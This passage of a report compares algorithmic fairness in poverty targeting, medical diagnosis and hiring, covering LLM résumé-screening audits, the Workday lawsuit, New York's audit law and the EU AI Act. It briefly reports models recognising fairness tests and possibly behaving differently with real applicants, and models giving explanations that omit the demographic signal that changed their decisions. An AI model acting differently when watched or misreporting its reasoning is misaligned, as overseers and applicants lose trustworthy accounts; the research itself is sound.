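Newer language models have narrowed the gaps in some tasks, but not consistently. Results also vary within a generation and between countries. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the size of the biases depended on the model and the task. Qwen's answers suggested that women needed less pain medication. By late 2026, developers had released more capable models than any of those tested, so the audits are somewhat out of date.

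Changing the patient's description is also a limited test. The cost-based hospital algorithm would have passed it because it never used race. A household poverty formula that leaves out ethnicity would also pass, even if it regularly overestimated a minority's consumption. To detect these errors, auditors have to compare the predictions with patients' actual health or households' actual consumption.

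### Confirmation, individuals and fixed budgets

Missed cases are easier to detect in medicine, because doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later. If a model misses a tumour, a later scan or biopsy may reveal it, and the hospital can then count the missed patients in each group. An aid agency seldom measures the consumption of a family it has turned down, and if interviewers visit a year later, the family's circumstances may have changed.

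Patients who struggle to get appointments are less likely to return after a model clears them, so hospital records may understate missed illness in the groups with the least access to care. The X-ray studies also relied largely on doctors' reports rather than confirmed outcomes. Medical ground truth therefore contains errors, though it is usually easier to improve than poverty survey data.

Another difference is that a diagnostic model assesses individual patients, while a satellite map scores areas. Researchers could calculate the rate of missed illness for Hispanic women because each woman had her own prediction. On a map, everyone in a village has the same score, so women and men there cannot receive different estimates. Estimates for ethnic groups can differ only to the extent that the groups live in different places. A small gap between groups is less reassuring on a map than in an X-ray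 study, because the map may still miss every poor household in a village that is well off on average. Phone scores and household formulas are closer to medical tools because they score individual people or households.

The consequences of errors in medical diagnosis and poverty mapping differ most when the aid budget is fixed. Suppose a hospital lowers the cutoff for recalling women after an X-ray, and this identifies 30 more women who are ill but also recalls 90 more who are healthy. The hospital has to pay for 120 extra appointments, but men's diagnoses are unaffected. If an agency with money for 300 districts selects 30 more urban ones, however, it has to drop 30 rural ones. False alarms also differ, because a healthy patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy, while a family just above the poverty line still benefits from a payment.

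Hospitals can therefore use separate cutoffs without taking help from another group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the number of cutoffs multiplies with each added trait. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands would require 40, and some of those groups would have too few patients to set a cutoff reliably. People also do not always report their race consistently. Equalizing both kinds of error may even require a hospital to make worse decisions for some groups. Urban and rural quotas need only two cutoffs, which agencies can often set using official labels.

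Some medical tools ration help, as aid programmes do. The hospital algorithm selected a fixed 3% of patients, so raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% would have cut the White share from 82.3% to 53.5%. In an emergency department, moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer. The 120 extra recalls in the X-ray example will also delay other patients' diagnoses unless the hospital has spare capacity.

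## Hiring tools: the same faults and different ones

Employers also use algorithms to ration recruiters' attention and places on a shortlist. They use these tools at several stages of hiring, and the tools learn from different data at each stage.

| Stage | What the tool decides | What it usually learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Who sees a job advert | How users responded to earlier adverts |
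| Résumé ranking | Whose application a recruiter reads | Past applications and hires or, for language models, general text |
| Tests | Who passes an online game or questionnaire | The results of current employees |
| Interviews | How highly an applicant's answers score | Earlier interviews and how people rated them |

The best-known failure was an experimental Amazon tool, begun in 2014, that rated résumés from one to five stars (Dastin 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). It was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men (Recruiter 2018, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*). The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, those of graduates of certain women's colleges. Amazon noticed the problem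 in 2015 and made the tool treat such terms as neutral. It dropped the project by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways (Privacy International, *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*). These accounts rely on anonymous sources and give no error rates.

### The outcomes an employer never sees

Amazon's tool could learn only from people who had already applied. Many hiring models have even less to learn from, because an employer finds out how good applicants are only if it interviews or hires them.

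Suppose an employer interviewed 45 applicants from universities it knows well and hired 9, and interviewed 5 from other universities and hired none. A model trained on these results rates applicants from the other universities as poor prospects. But even if both groups are equally good and each applicant has a 20% chance of being hired, five interviews will lead to no hires 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the employer follows the model, it stops interviewing people from the other universities and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

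*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied this problem with 88,666 applications to a large American company. It compared the company's recruiters with two models. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while the exploring model also gives extra credit for uncertainty. For example, if one applicant's chance is probably 20% and at most 25%, and another's is probably 12% but could be as high as 30%, the exploring model picks the second and learns from the result.

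| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Both models chose more people the company would hire, but the standard model cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews by more than half.

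The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the rates from similar applicants who did get an interview. This works only if recruiters had not spotted weaknesses that aren't in the data. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which supports this assumption. However, a good applicant in this study is one the company hires, so a model could also learn any prejudice among the company's interviewers.

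Wrongful rejections are easier to detect in poverty mapping than in hiring. An agency can find out how poor rejected households are by surveying a random sample of them, without giving them aid. In Bangladesh, for example, researchers used the consumption survey to check every selection method against the same families. An employer would have to hire a random sample of rejected applicants to learn as much about their work.

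Agencies can lose this advantage if they collect data only in places a model selects. Under Pettersson and colleagues' procedure, for instance, interviewers do not visit neighbourhoods that the map has ruled out. If an agency retrained the map only on data from the neighbourhoods it visited, a slum wrongly ruled out would never enter the training data.

### Changing only the name

Auditors test résumé tools much as they test medical language models: they submit the same résumé under different names and compare the results.

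In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They added names to 554 real résumés, compared each résumé with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests that compared them.

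These percentages count tests in which the difference was statistically significant, so they do not show how large the disadvantage was. The race result also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text, to match the American population. When the names were equally common, Black names did better in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The main experiment is closer to what real applicants face, but the 52% result suggests that the models were reacting largely to how rare a name was, which would still disadvantage Black applicants with rare names.

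Audits of language models that answer questions have mostly found smaller effects, often in the opposite direction. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, which they described on VoxDev, An and colleagues also found that models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

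In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call applicants back. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and White names, and twice as many pairs of men and women. The table shows results for five of the models. Positive numbers mean more callbacks for White applicants or for men.

| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
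| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gender gap for Gemini and both gaps for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance. For comparison, a field experiment with 108 large American companies found that human-run hiring favoured White names by 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, although the claim that the direction of the gap reversed after 2023 is based on a single older model.

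A small average gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the decision in 15% of the pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points in favour of Black names.

### Why the audits disagree

The model's version only partly explains why audits disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* notes that two earlier audits tested the same version of ChatGPT on résumés, and one found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

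The bias language models show when screening candidates depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple screening task with an instruction to avoid bias, and found almost none. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

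The wording of a job advert can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) asked six models to play jobseekers and rate their interest in an advert from 1 to 10. When adverts contained coded language suggesting exclusion, the models gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8, when playing Black jobseekers. The effect of a name on a résumé's score can also change with the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model scored an underqualified résumé lower once it carried a name, whereas another scored a well-qualified résumé for a different job higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that the preference for women extends beyond Western prompts to five models that read Japanese résumés.

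Some apparent bias comes from the audit itself. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 40,726 requests to ask five recent models to rate applicants one at a time, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the ranking task, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as belonging to any demographic group did.

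This affects audits that force a model to choose. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models declared a tie for every set of applications that differed only in name. A model that isn't allowed to declare a tie has to rank them anyway, and their position in the list can determine the ranking. When asked, the models also nearly always identified these obvious comparisons as fairness tests, so they may behave differently with real applicants. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and still found no significant difference.

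An audit of charitable aid prompted their study. In that audit, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or medical triage. When they repeated the original aid test, both effects had the same direction as before but could have been due to chance. An agency that used a language model to sort written requests for help would need to test the model in the format it planned to use, whether rating or ranking.

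These null results are compatible with small gaps in individual models. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about one point in Qwen3.5-397B, one of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models. If the other four had no gap, the average gap across the five would be about 0.2 points, too small for Vohra and Ravikiran to detect.

### Evidence from real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to real people, which fictitious résumés can't show. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games, made by the company pymetrics, that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database.

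Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Such gaps may not show up in the totals because differences in one position can offset opposite differences in another. A national audit of a poverty map can similarly miss regional errors that offset each other.

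The games contained no direct information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the extent of the problem is uncertain. The study also did not test whether the games predict good work.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs, found that different stages of hiring affected women in opposite ways. Applicants asked to record interview answers alone were 45 percentage points less likely to continue than those who needed no interview. Women were 5 points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview, but equally likely to continue when none was required. A commercial AI tool then gave the women who finished higher scores than professional recruiters gave them. Shortlists based on the tool's scores contained over 10 points more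 women and over 7 points more people from under-represented minorities.

The AI scores also predicted applicants' employment a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. Avery and colleagues followed applicants regardless of their scores, which partly avoids the missing-outcome problem. But other employers decided who got those later jobs, so a score that reflected common prejudices could look accurate. Most of the hundred largest American companies use the tool, and its scores may predict hiring partly because some of those companies act on them.

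An AI system can also conduct the interview and leave the decision to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person, and that those hired were no less productive. The experiment covered customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants reported gender discrimination half as often with the AI interviewer. That figure measures what applicants perceived, and they may find discrimination harder to recognise in a machine.

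### Stand-ins for a protected trait

Deleting names from résumés leaves other clues to race and gender. Postcodes can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated, and *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes how employers may infer gender from the wording of a résumé. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black university or at a mostly White one of similar standing. Models favoured the candidates from historically Black universities. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender, even in 63 cases where changing the demographic signal had reversed a decision, so a recruiter would not have noticed the bias by reading them.

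Roofs, roads and phone use are similar clues on the poverty side, but they also hold real information about wealth. An applicant's race says nothing about whether they can do the job, so Karvonen and Marks could try to remove the racial signal from inside the models. They found the direction in which a model's internal numbers differ between Black and White candidates, and moved every candidate to the midpoint:

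v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of internal numbers, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint. With a second direction for gender, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, usually with little loss of general ability.

### People who never apply

Some people drop out before any model scores them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared adverts for jobs with similar requirements but different shares of men and women. It found that Facebook's delivery of the adverts was skewed by gender in all three job categories, while LinkedIn's was not in two of the three.

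Suppose an advert reaches 600 of 1,000 qualified men and 300 of 1,000 qualified women, and everyone it reaches applies. A tool that passes 10% of the applicants in each group treats applicants equally, but it passes 60 men and only 30 women. The same arithmetic applies to rural women without phones in Togo.

An aid programme has a stronger reason than an employer to look for people outside its own records. An employer can fill its vacancies even if many qualified people never hear of them, but an aid programme that misses poor families has failed at its main task.

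### Gaming the criteria

Applicants can improve a résumé without becoming better workers. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, those offered software that improved their writing were hired more often. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) points out that clearer writing may simply help employers understand an applicant's real skills. AI can also add false claims. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which neither instructions to the model nor human checks removed every subtle error.

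Families can manipulate household questionnaires in a similar way, by hiding a television or leaving out a source of income. Phone subscribers can change their scores by making fewer calls. A village would find it much harder to manipulate satellite-based scores, because it would have to change its roofs or roads. Manipulation also harms poor families more than jobseekers when it means selling a useful car or giving up calls that might lead to work.

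### What counts as merit

Researchers disagree about how to measure poverty, but they broadly agree that consumption is a reasonable standard. They can therefore measure how far an asset index departs from it. Hiring has no comparable standard. Li and colleagues counted an applicant as good if the company would hire them, pymetrics looked for people who resembled current employees, and Avery and colleagues used later employment. The same applicant could do well by one measure and badly by another. All three measures depend on employers' earlier decisions, which may have been unfair.

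This helps explain why equal selection rates are more attractive in hiring than in aid. If nobody can measure merit reliably, a large gap between groups may reflect the measure rather than the applicants, and equal rates limit the resulting harm. In aid, surveys can show that the groups' needs really differ.

Shortlisting groups at equal rates may still not lead to equal hiring. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) found that equal shortlisting does little for diversity when managers judge applicants much as the algorithm does, because they then reject the people who were added to equalise the rates. The study proposes a screening algorithm that judges applicants less like the managers do. An agency that reserves aid for urban neighbourhoods faces this problem only if a later step, such as a household formula, screens the residents again.

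### One vendor, many rejections

Jobseekers can usually recover from one employer's mistake by applying to another, but this works less well if both employers buy their tools from the same company. On average, pymetrics models rejected 42% of applicants. If each decision were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four such positions would be rejected from all four (0.42⁴), but 10% were. Bommasani and colleagues still found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce after allowing for some positions being harder to get than others. They found no such excess in the earlier field experiment with 108 companies.

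Applying to more positions helps people avoid being rejected everywhere. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant passed at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

A poor family usually has only one government to apply to, whereas a rejected job applicant can try other employers. If several programmes use the same household registry, a single wrong score can exclude the family from all of them.

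## Law, appeal and the alternative to the algorithm

A rejected jobseeker in the United States can sue the maker of a hiring algorithm, but a family left out by a poverty map can usually complain only through the programme's own procedure, if it has one. Of the three fields, hiring has the most law on unfair algorithms, so it best shows what such law can and can't achieve.

### Discrimination law and the case against Workday

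Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and also disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice screens out one group more than another. A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
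3. The applicants can still win if the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparity.

The four-fifths guideline matters mainly in the first step. It helps federal agencies decide which gaps deserve attention, so an employer can fail it and still win a case by justifying its hiring test.

Federal agencies now do less to enforce this part of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that an April 2025 executive order opposed disparate-impact enforcement and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency in this area, deleted AI guidance. The order did not change the statute, and applicants can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected state agencies and private lawsuits to take over enforcement.

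In the most closely watched private lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday does not hire people for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. The court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because employers had plausibly delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to Workday.

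In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for this preliminary step is low and that the court reviews it more closely after both sides have gathered evidence. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and a disability claim to continue, HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only employees can bring such claims.

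More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Members of the age group must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of them. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had to hand over contain no ages.

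Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a useful comparison would need the rejection rate for each age group at both sets of employers. The judge has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

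### New York's audit law

The Workday case shows how hard it is to prove harm from a tool when applicants don't know whether it scored them. New York City's Local Law 144 is supposed to help. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor check their automated hiring tools for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor calculates the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

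In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The department struggled to spot violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

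Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, although this forecast covers the department's work in general. Illinois has gone further than New York by explicitly banning discriminatory uses of AI. Its human rights law has included this ban since January 2026, along with a requirement that employers give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

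Stricter enforcement would not fix the measure itself, because a published ratio that pools many jobs can hide the jobs with the worst ratios. The pymetrics models described earlier passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for Black applicants in about a tenth of positions.

### Separate cutoffs in hiring and regional quotas in aid

In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported aptitude-test results as percentiles within each racial group, so a Black and a White applicant with the same raw score could receive different percentiles. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

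If a test underrates one group, an American employer has to change the test and apply the new one to everybody. Removing bias from a model before anyone applies, as pymetrics tried to do, is probably safer legally than correcting the results afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better.

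Aid programmes face no comparable ban on regional quotas. Where a family lives is not usually a protected trait, and governments need to show that every region gets something. Aiken and colleagues report that Togo's government chose to cover 100 cantons partly to avoid concentrating aid too heavily in specific regions. In its first phase, Novissi also paid women more than men, at 12,250 CFA francs a month compared with 10,500. An American employer could not lawfully set wages by sex in this way.

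The ban on separate cutoffs is also particular to the United States. Public employers in India set separate cutoffs for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, and the constitution allows them to reserve jobs for these groups.

Hiring and aid differ less morally than they do legally. An urban quota can treat two equally poor families differently because of their address, and where ethnic groups live apart, a regional quota is partly an ethnic quota. The better argument for quotas in aid is that an agency can use a survey to check whether a region's share of the money matches its share of the poor, while employers have no similar way to check merit.

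### Rules for medical tools

American law treats software that reads medical images as a medical device, so its maker usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised developers to use data that represent the intended patients and to report accuracy for subgroups such as women or older people. Such guidance is not binding, and the draft set no limit on how much rates of missed illness may differ between subgroups.

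The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness would probably not need this clearance, because it assigned extra care and did not diagnose anyone. But from May 2025, a federal rule issued in 2024 required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that searched only for such inputs would have missed the cost-based algorithm, which never used race, but the rule also banned discrimination through decision tools in general.

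### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act covers all three fields. Its high-risk category includes AI used for hiring, AI used to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and AI in many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, among other duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these rules in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

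| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools, benefit eligibility and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on these dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems.

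The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and benefits, seriously harms them. The right is not in the chapter whose rules were delayed, but that chapter defines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before December 2027.

One amendment already helps auditors by letting companies and agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in many more kinds of AI system. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The missing ages in the Workday case show why auditors need personal data, but the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

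The Act would rarely protect people in poor countries. It covers systems sold or used in the EU, so a ministry in Togo that scores Togolese citizens is outside it. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a European government that ran such a score from its own offices. Even within Europe, a map that ranks villages might not fall under the benefits category, which is about judging whether people are eligible.

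### What binds ministries, aid agencies and the World Bank

The most relevant national laws in poor countries are usually those on data protection. Many resemble the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person and usually lets that person ask for human review. Kenya and Togo passed data protection laws in 2019. Jordan passed one in 2023, a few months after Human Rights Watch called for it in its investigation of Takaful.

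These laws protect personal data, including phone records and household questionnaires. An estimate of a village's average wealth is not normally personal data, so residents have no right to see or correct it. The satellite map is therefore the least legally accountable method, even though it can exclude a whole village at once.

UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. They adopted common principles on personal data in 2018, but a refugee cannot enforce these in court. Charities must follow the laws of the countries where they work and the terms of their donors' contracts. Many have also signed up to the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code that covers handling complaints. Humanitarian agencies also commit to impartiality, which means giving aid according to need alone. None of these general commitments sets a numerical limit on how much exclusion error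 can differ between groups.

World Bank loans have more detailed conditions. Since October 2018, governments that borrow for new investment projects have had to consider whether disadvantaged groups might face discrimination in access to the projects' benefits, and to set up a complaints procedure. People who believe that the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies can also complain to its Inspection Panel, which investigates the Bank's conduct but does not recalculate a family's score.

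The Bank still has more influence over these systems than most national regulators. Human Rights Watch reports that eight of the ten countries that borrow from the Bank in the Middle East and North Africa have received loans to upgrade their technology for delivering benefits. It wants the Bank to publish audits of every programme it finances that uses algorithmic decisions, including the rate of exclusion errors, the reasons for them and the steps taken to correct them. If the Bank made such audits a condition of its loans, it could set a common standard across dozens of countries.

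### Whether a rejected family can learn why and appeal

The appeals process in Jordan's Takaful programme shows that appeals can be of limited use even when each household has its own score. Rejected applicants learn that they are "not among the poorest". Because the formula is secret, a family can't tell whether to dispute the formula or a mistake in the records, which come from 37 government agencies.

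Human Rights Watch recommended more staff for appeals, in-person help and a campaign to publicise the process. Cost can also be an obstacle. One applicant, Misha'al, paid 2 dinars to travel to a shop about 35 kilometres away and another 3 for help with the online form. Appealing a rejection the same way would have cost him another 5 dinars, with no assurance of success.

People in Colombia have more recourse because they can look up their classification in the Sisbén registry online and ask their municipality for a new survey if they think it is wrong.

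A satellite score is much harder to challenge. In Togo, the canton on a person's voter registration determined whether they could apply, so someone might be able to show that the register had the wrong canton. But showing that the map had ranked the canton wrongly would take a survey of the canton, which the government lacked, because one family's poverty does not disprove an estimate of the average.

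An agency can easily explain to someone that they have no phone score because they made no recent calls. It is much harder to explain a score that combines hundreds of features, and a list of those features would not help a family prove that it was poor. Direct proof is slow, since the consumption survey used to test the Togo scores took about three hours per household and asked about more than 200 items.

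A short household questionnaire would be a cheaper way to decide appeals. If 1,000 people appealed after the phone model rejected them, and each visit cost $4, the median price of a proxy means test in earlier research, the visits would cost $4,000. At the accuracy measured in rural Togo, about 216 of every 1,000 rejected people belong to the poorest 29%, and the share among those who appeal would be higher if poorer people were more likely to appeal. Each payment would be about $89 with a budget like rural Novissi's, which was $4 million for 29% of 154,238 registrants. Paying the 216 people would cost about another $19,000.

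The agency can therefore afford to check appeals, but it has to set aside money for the people who win. Otherwise each successful appeal either takes a payment from somebody else or comes after the budget has run out. There appears to be no public record of how many people in Togo challenged a phone score or how many succeeded.

Patients and jobseekers also have trouble learning how a model judged them. But a patient can ask a doctor for a second opinion without knowing anything about the model, and a jobseeker can apply elsewhere.

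### What to compare the algorithm with

Defenders of these systems compare them with what a government could otherwise have done. Aiken and colleagues judged that methods requiring a household registry were not feasible in Togo in 2020, because the government could not build a registry during the pandemic. If it had rejected the phone scores as unfair, it would have had to use a method such as geographic targeting, which missed more of the poor in the rural programme.

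The same reasoning applies to human discretion and to having no programme. An official who picks recipients may be prejudiced and leaves no score to audit, and cancelling the programme excludes everyone. Paying all 154,238 registrants was feasible, but the $4 million would have given them $26 each. In Aiken and colleagues' simulations, every targeting method produced more welfare than paying everyone, provided the number of recipients and the payment size were well chosen.

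Critics object that this comparison takes the budget and the missing data as given, although governments and lenders are responsible for both. Human Rights Watch starts instead from the right to social security in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which Jordan and Togo have both joined. If everyone in need has a right to support, a programme that ranks families and stops when the money runs out violates the rights of those below the cutoff, even if its ranking is perfect. Making the algorithm more accurate would change which families are left out without reducing their number.

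Human Rights Watch suggests that governments that cannot yet afford universal benefits start with all children under a certain age and raise the age limit over time. Such a benefit would miss poor people without young children, but a rejected family could appeal with a birth certificate.

The covenant narrows the gap between the two sides because it requires states to realise these rights progressively, using the maximum of their available resources. Critics therefore have to take limited budgets into account, and defenders have to ask whether the budget could be larger. The defenders' comparison is convincing for an emergency programme that has to pay people within months. It is less convincing for Takaful, which began in 2019, because the longer a programme lasts, the more time the government has had to build something better.

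Diagnosis and hiring tools should also be compared with the feasible alternative, including the doctors and recruiters they would replace. The X-ray model CheXzero had larger gaps between groups than three radiologists did, so replacing a hospital's radiologists with it would probably make diagnoses less fair. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative may be that nobody reads the X-ray, and a model with such gaps could still help every group. Critics who believe in a right to health care would answer that those patients are entitled to a radiologist. The cost-based hospital algorithm fails even the defenders' test of comparison with a feasible alternative, because the hospital's own data were enough to train a model to predict illness.

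In hiring, American law already includes a version of this test, since applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. The exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* could be such an alternative, since it selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the standard model, though its estimated hiring rate was somewhat lower. A court would have to decide whether that rate still met the company's needs. Appealing to rights adds less in hiring than in aid or medicine, because applicants have a right to fair treatment but not to a particular job.

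The table sets the three fields side by side.

| | Poverty and need mapping | Medical diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Consumption, assets or hunger | Disease, or sometimes the cost of care | Past hiring decisions or similarity to current staff |
| Unit | Place, household or phone subscriber | Patient | Applicant |
| Usual fairness measure | Exclusion error or selection gap | Gap in missed diagnoses | Ratio of selection rates |
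| Main harm | A poor family receives no aid | An ill patient goes untreated | A qualified applicant loses a chance of work |
| Who audits | Mostly academic researchers | Developers, regulators, hospitals and researchers | Paid auditors, researchers and parties to lawsuits |
| Appeal | Possible for some household scores, rarely for maps | Second opinion, complaint or lawsuit | Lawsuit, if the applicant can show that the tool scored them |
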